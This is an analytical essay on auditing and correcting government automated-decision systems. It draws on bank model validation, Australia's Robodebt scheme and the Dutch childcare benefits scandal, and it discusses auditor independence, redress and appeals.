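An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason not to upset that client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their auditors, while others were randomly assigned one. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors could also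 earn more for accuracy.

These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell which helped most. An auditor of a hiring tool has the same incentive to please the client. An AI system is also harder to recheck than a chimney, where a second inspector can take the same reading with the same instrument, and this if anything makes the incentive more dangerous.

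The company that sells a system can reasonably pay for the audit as long as somebody else chooses the auditor. Under the EU's July 2026 amendment, the Commission appoints the assessor and can dismiss it for poor work, while the supplier pays. This applies only to the narrow group of systems that the Commission supervises directly and that need an outside assessment. A city could get much the same result by having its audit office pick the auditor and writing the fee into the supplier's contract.

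Public auditors depend on parliament or the government for their budgets, rather than on clients, so an office that embarrasses ministers can end up short of staff. Multi-year funding reduces this risk, as does letting parliament decide the budget without the finance ministry's approval.

### How banks check their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans and measure risk. In 2011, American bank supervisors published guidance on checking these models, under a document the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. The supervisors defined model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused, and asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one validated.

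Banks have their models validated by people who did not build them and won't use them. These validators examine whether the theory and data behind a model make sense, monitor whether it still works as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. Each bank's internal auditors then check that the validators are doing their job.

The guidance called this work "effective challenge", which requires the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence to get the model changed. Many public-sector arrangements have only one or two of these. The Dutch court had the incentives and considerable competence, but the most it could do to influence the police was write to the minister.

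American supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the general approach but does not cover generative AI or AI agents. An agency that wants to validate a letter-summarising tool in the same way will therefore have to work out many of the details itself.

Pressure can also weaken validation inside a bank. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model that the traders wanted quickly and that made a large trading position look about half as risky as the old model had. A spreadsheet behind the new model mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The position later lost more than $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found that the reviewers had not been thorough enough and had felt pressure to hurry. They were formally independent but did not have enough influence to reject the model or delay its approval.

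Public agencies could still copy much of this. A benefits department could require a validator's signature before a model goes live, let the validator limit the model to cases it handles well, and repeat the validation every year or after any major change. The American memorandum already calls for an independent reviewer, but reviewing an impact assessment is much less work than rerunning the model.

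Small agencies can't each employ a team of validators. *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) reports that 88 percent of the organisations it covered had no more than three AI systems. Small agencies would do better to share validators, who would also be more independent if they worked for a different department. Banks also have a supervisor who visits regularly and can restrict their business. That advantage is harder to copy, and an agency that overrules its validators usually faces no equivalent supervisor.

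### A city, a health service and a tax agency

A city that buys traffic cameras from one supplier has little expertise or bargaining power. Its own audit office probably can't help, at least in the Netherlands. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) reports that only a few local audit institutions there look at AI, and only sporadically. A paid outside auditor makes sense here, provided the supplier doesn't choose the auditor.

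Cities that use the same system should share the cost of a full technical audit. If the audit cost £200,000 and 20 cities used the system, each would pay £10,000. Each city would then need to check only a sample of its own fines, and one person could judge 1,000 photographs in about 17 hours. The shared audit can't replace this local check, because one city's cameras may have a worse view than another's.

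A national health service is large enough to have its own validation unit. The unit could test each tool once in depth and then help hospitals test it on their own patients, since the sepsis model needed a different alert threshold in almost every health system. It has clinicians to judge difficult cases and can read patients' records without sending them outside the service. It should have the authority to suspend a tool and should report to someone other than the executive who bought it. A public auditor or health inspectorate can check every few years that the unit isn't just approving every tool it receives.

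Tax differs from the other areas because a private auditor would need access to confidential returns and to the rules for selecting which returns to examine, which tax evaders could exploit. The EU's rules mostly don't address the subject. The best arrangement is a permanent public inspector with full legal access, like the one that oversees the IRS, and validators inside the agency who use the random examinations to test each model. The inspector should publish error rates and differences between groups, even where the model's details have to stay secret. The American inspector can make recommendations but can't order changes, so a legislature that wants results has to call in the tax commissioner and ask about them.

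### Cost, duplication and delay

An audit may cost more than a small system saves. The UK's model for benefit advances directly saved less than £5 million over three years, or under £1.7 million a year. If a full audit cost £500,000, an annual one would use up at least 30 percent of those savings. A full audit every three years, with a cheap random sample in between, would be more sensible. But if the model delays payments to people who have done nothing wrong, the audit shouldn't be judged against the savings. The department shouldn't use the model if it can't afford to find out how often that happens.

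The complaint about duplication is largely justified. A hospital tool may need a medical-device assessment, a data protection assessment, a rights assessment and a review by the hospital's own ethics committee, all of which cover what the tool is for and what could go wrong. All four can be completed without anyone counting the tool's errors. The EU now lets agencies reuse one assessment in another, which removes some of the repetition. Agencies could also keep one shared file of test results, logs and known failures, which would give reviewers more time for their own tests.

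Delaying a useful tool can also harm people. If a sepsis model works, patients may die while a committee considers it. The Dutch court found that switching an algorithm off can do harm too. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more to do by hand and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. An agency can reasonably start with a limited trial of a tool that offers extra help, and audit it as it runs. But if a tool fines people or stops their income, the audit should come first, because otherwise the people it wrongly selects would lose money while the agency tests it.

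The EU said it needed the postponement because technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their regulators, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. Those are fair reasons not to penalise a supplier for missing a standard that has not been written, but much weaker reasons for an agency to wait until 2027, or until 2030 with an older system, before it keeps its logs and gives its reviewers enough time to read the file.

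## From an audit finding to a correction

Repairing faulty software protects future cases but does not help the people the software has already harmed. The agency has to find those people and correct their cases, and the auditor needs proof that it has done so.

| Step | Who must do it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the system | The senior official responsible for it | A dated order, and logs with no further decisions of the faulty kind |
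| Identify everyone affected | The agency's data staff, with the supplier's help | The search they ran, the list it produced, and a check of random people left off the list |
| Reopen their cases | Staff who did not make the first decision | A new decision for each person, with the evidence behind it |
| Repay or treat them | The payments office, or a clinician | Bank transfers, cancelled penalty points or completed appointments |
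| Fix the cause | The supplier, the agency, or the legislature if the law is at fault | A new version number and a description of the change |
| Test again | The auditor | Results on the cases that failed before and on a fresh random sample |

Stopping comes first because the other steps can take years. An agency can sometimes do this without switching the system off, for example by still calculating debts but not collecting them until someone has checked each one.

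If a written rule is wrong, staff can find the people affected by searching for every decision that used it. A machine-learned model may have no single rule to search for, so the agency has to run a corrected model on the old inputs and list the people whose results change. It can't do this if it has deleted the inputs. In health care, a correction also has to reach every copy of the record, since a hospital may already have sent a false diabetes diagnosis to a pharmacy and another clinic.

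### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was supposed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times reprints the inquiry's overview in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the employer's total for a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme divided this total equally among the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. Anyone who didn't explain the difference, or who confirmed the employer's total, could get a debt based on the average.

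In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. While on benefits she correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The system then calculates that she was overpaid by

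0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400

in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $5,200 in total. A 10 percent penalty brings the debt to $5,720, although she owes nothing.

Real debts could be just as wrong. Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) describes how the department claimed that a woman owed $2,754 for a few months in 2012. It sent eight letters to an address she had left, then took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. After she went to court, the department used its existing powers to ask her former employer and bank what she had earned, and found that she owed $1.48.

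### Five years of warnings

Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

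Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. Pilots had already shown that only about 40 percent of people responded. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with.

By then, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the main body representing welfare charities had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, also warned about it in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

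An outside examination instead helped to keep the scheme going. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, examined it in early 2017. The department handed over new legal advice in favour of averaging but not the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for the older advice, officials provided it along with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised many technical problems but did not address whether the scheme was legal, and it concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then used the report to answer their critics for two years, an example of audit washing.

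In August 2018 a law firm rejected averaging in draft advice, which the department never had finalised. The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached the same view in September 2019. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November, just before it conceded Amato's case. In 2020 it promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, and it wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

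Opacity explains very little of this delay. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so the people who received them had trouble seeing what was wrong. But officials, ministers' advisers and the Ombudsman needed only long division to check it. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) says that even an early version of ChatGPT can spot the flaw. The government had counted on the savings, and officials who knew about the legal problem kept it from people who might have stopped the scheme.

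Compensation for the harm took much longer than the refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a court approved $475 million for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier $112 million settlement. That averages $3,800 each. Parliament had to pass a law in September so that the money wouldn't count as income and reduce people's current benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme stopped.

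### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and may have to repay it later. For years, the tax authority's benefits office stopped payments to families it suspected of fraud. It also demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

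It took several groups of people more than six years to uncover what had happened.

| When | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Families and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez | The office had stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency, and they began to contest this |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority | She advised that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but managers did not follow her advice |
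| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | The office had treated 232 of these families unfairly, and should compensate them |
| 2018–2019 | Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten | The problem went far beyond one agency, and officials had withheld information |
| July 2020 | Data protection authority | The office had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way |
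| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee | Ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents |

The government resigned in January 2021. The families had known from the start that something was wrong, but each could see only its own file. The journalists and MPs could show a pattern because they collected many cases and kept asking for documents.

The data protection authority found that the benefits office had used a self-learning model to pick out high-risk applications for staff to check, and that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Applicants could not have learned this from a letter about missing receipts. In its annual report for 2023, the authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

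### Why Dutch redress has taken so long

About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications website. At the end of 2025, eight years after the ombudsman recommended compensation, the redress agency finished its main assessments for all but some parents who were hard to reach. Every parent it recognised as a victim got at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The Dutch government put the total at just over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents.

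Many parents had lost more than this. By June 2026 over 20,000 had claimed further damages, and the government expected about 26,000 claims in total, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The original committee for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved the parents waiting for it to two faster routes and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

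That date looks doubtful. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that a foundation handling one of the routes was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach at least 675. The foundation had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take two years at 300 a month, and four in five parents were choosing its route over the quicker online one. The highest administrative court ruled in June that fines for late decisions no longer gave the state an effective incentive.

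Australia could calculate its refunds from its own records of the money it had taken, but there was no such record of what a Dutch family lost when it had to sell its home. The harm also affected people who had never applied for the benefit. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a ruling, published on 25 November, that the state is liable for harm to a victim's children.

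Poor records have also made it hard to tell who was a victim. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of redress, called this account incorrect and incomplete. The surviving records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. She said the only way to find out would be to reassess the parents, which she refused to do because the state had promised they could keep the money. Her decision is humane, but she would not have had to make it if there had been a complete audit trail.

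### What the two cases can show about machine learning

Robodebt involved no machine learning. In the Netherlands, a machine-learning model chose some of the applications to check, but officials targeted the 300 families in 2014 because of the childminding agency they used. The all-or-nothing rule, which people had written and judges had upheld, then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts.

The two cases show that a government can leave a fault uncorrected for years even when the method is easy to check. We can't tell from them whether machine-learned systems go wrong more often than simple ones, because both cases became famous for how badly they went. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a model that an agency repaired within a week, or into one whose errors are still undiscovered. Far fewer people have heard of Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city stopped after a three-month pilot.

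Machine learning probably makes a fault harder to find without making it much easier to correct. Lawyers could reject income averaging after reading a description of it, but a description of a neural network would not have been enough. The network's mistakes might also look unrelated, so a journalist with a pile of letters would find it harder to notice a pattern. Even after someone has proved the fault, the agency still has to admit it and pay, and neither government did so quickly.

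### Which errors appeals miss

Appeals uncovered the fault in Robodebt hundreds of times. Kyrou (2024), then head of the tribunal that heard these appeals, gives the figures in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The department was therefore losing roughly four out of five cases decided on this point.

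Each decision corrected only one person's debt. There was about one adverse decision for every 880 people who later got refunds. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them, and the department kept using averages. The department chose not to challenge the rulings in a higher forum. According to an internal recommendation from May 2018, a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

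An agency can also leave a fault uncorrected by conceding an individual case. When another recipient challenged her Robodebt debt in court in early 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on the method.

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions with important legal conclusions and tell ministers about systemic problems, and a panel of senior members can give guidance that other members must consider. Kyrou was confident that these changes together would prevent another Robodebt, but conceded that a department could still avoid a ruling from the panel by settling. The early signs were mixed. In the month the new tribunal opened, the social services department announced that it would review some old debts using its own reading of the law, although a recent tribunal decision had cast doubt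 on that reading. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that the dispute concerned a different method of assigning income to fortnights from the one used in Robodebt.

The Ombudsman also examined how four agencies learn from appeals. None had a public strategy for this, and agencies often sent the tribunal their documents without attending the hearing. The tribunal received 40,799 new cases about the four agencies' decisions in the 11 months to May 2024. Half of the immigration department's cases took longer than 127 weeks, much longer than the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs. These figures cover all kinds of decisions, so they don't show how often people appeal against automated ones.

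People can appeal only if they know about a decision and suspect that it is wrong. A driver who gets a fine can check the photograph. A benefit claimant may know that she was refused without knowing that the software left a page of her letter out of its summary. If she appeals anyway and wins on the medical evidence, the agency will record a disagreement about her health and leave the software as it is.

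Other people never receive a decision. Nobody writes to tell a patient that an algorithm ranked her too low for an extra-care programme, or that a sepsis alarm failed to go off. If the agency's software fails to offer people a benefit they qualify for, they go without it. Appeals can't uncover these errors, however cheap and fast the tribunal is, so the agency has to look for them in random samples of the cases its system passed over.

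Better letters would help people who do receive a decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, where they use automated decisions and how the process works, and give people a clear way to seek a review. Stating the facts the software relied on in the letter itself would help even more. A woman who reads that the department thinks she earned $1,000 a fortnight all year can see the mistake without knowing anything about software.

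Appeal rates can fall because people give up or can't find the form, so a low rate doesn't prove that decisions are good, although agencies sometimes present it as evidence that they are. The share of Dutch parents who objected to their redress assessment fell from 24 to 17 percent after the redress agency took measures to limit objections, according to a government reply on 1848.nl. Better assessments or better-informed parents may explain the drop, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

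### Following up recommendations

Governments readily accept recommendations. Queensland's transport department accepted its auditors' recommendations on traffic cameras. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including one to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and the Australian Government accepted 56 of them, at least in principle. Accepting a recommendation "in principle" usually means that a government agrees with the aim but hasn't committed to the method or the funding.

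GAO checks after four years whether agencies have carried out its recommendations, and in recent years they had carried out between 70 and 80 percent. That rate covers all subjects, from fighter aircraft to school meals. Figures for AI alone are scarce, and a few individual audits, such as the one that left the IRS with three open recommendations on its selection models, are too small a sample to give a rate.

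A high completion rate may be weak evidence that a system now works. In a hypothetical example, an agency accepts all 40 of its auditors' recommendations and reports that it has completed 28. The auditors repeat their tests for 12 of those 28 and find the fault fixed in nine. The agency can truthfully announce that it has accepted 100 percent of the recommendations and completed 70 percent, but a citizen would learn more about whether the system works from the retest result of nine out of 12.

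Audit offices should publish all of these numbers and shouldn't close a recommendation about errors just because the agency has written a new policy. If the auditors found that 3 percent of a random sample of fines were wrong, they should draw a new sample after the repair. They should also contact a few dozen people on the list of those affected and ask whether the money arrived.
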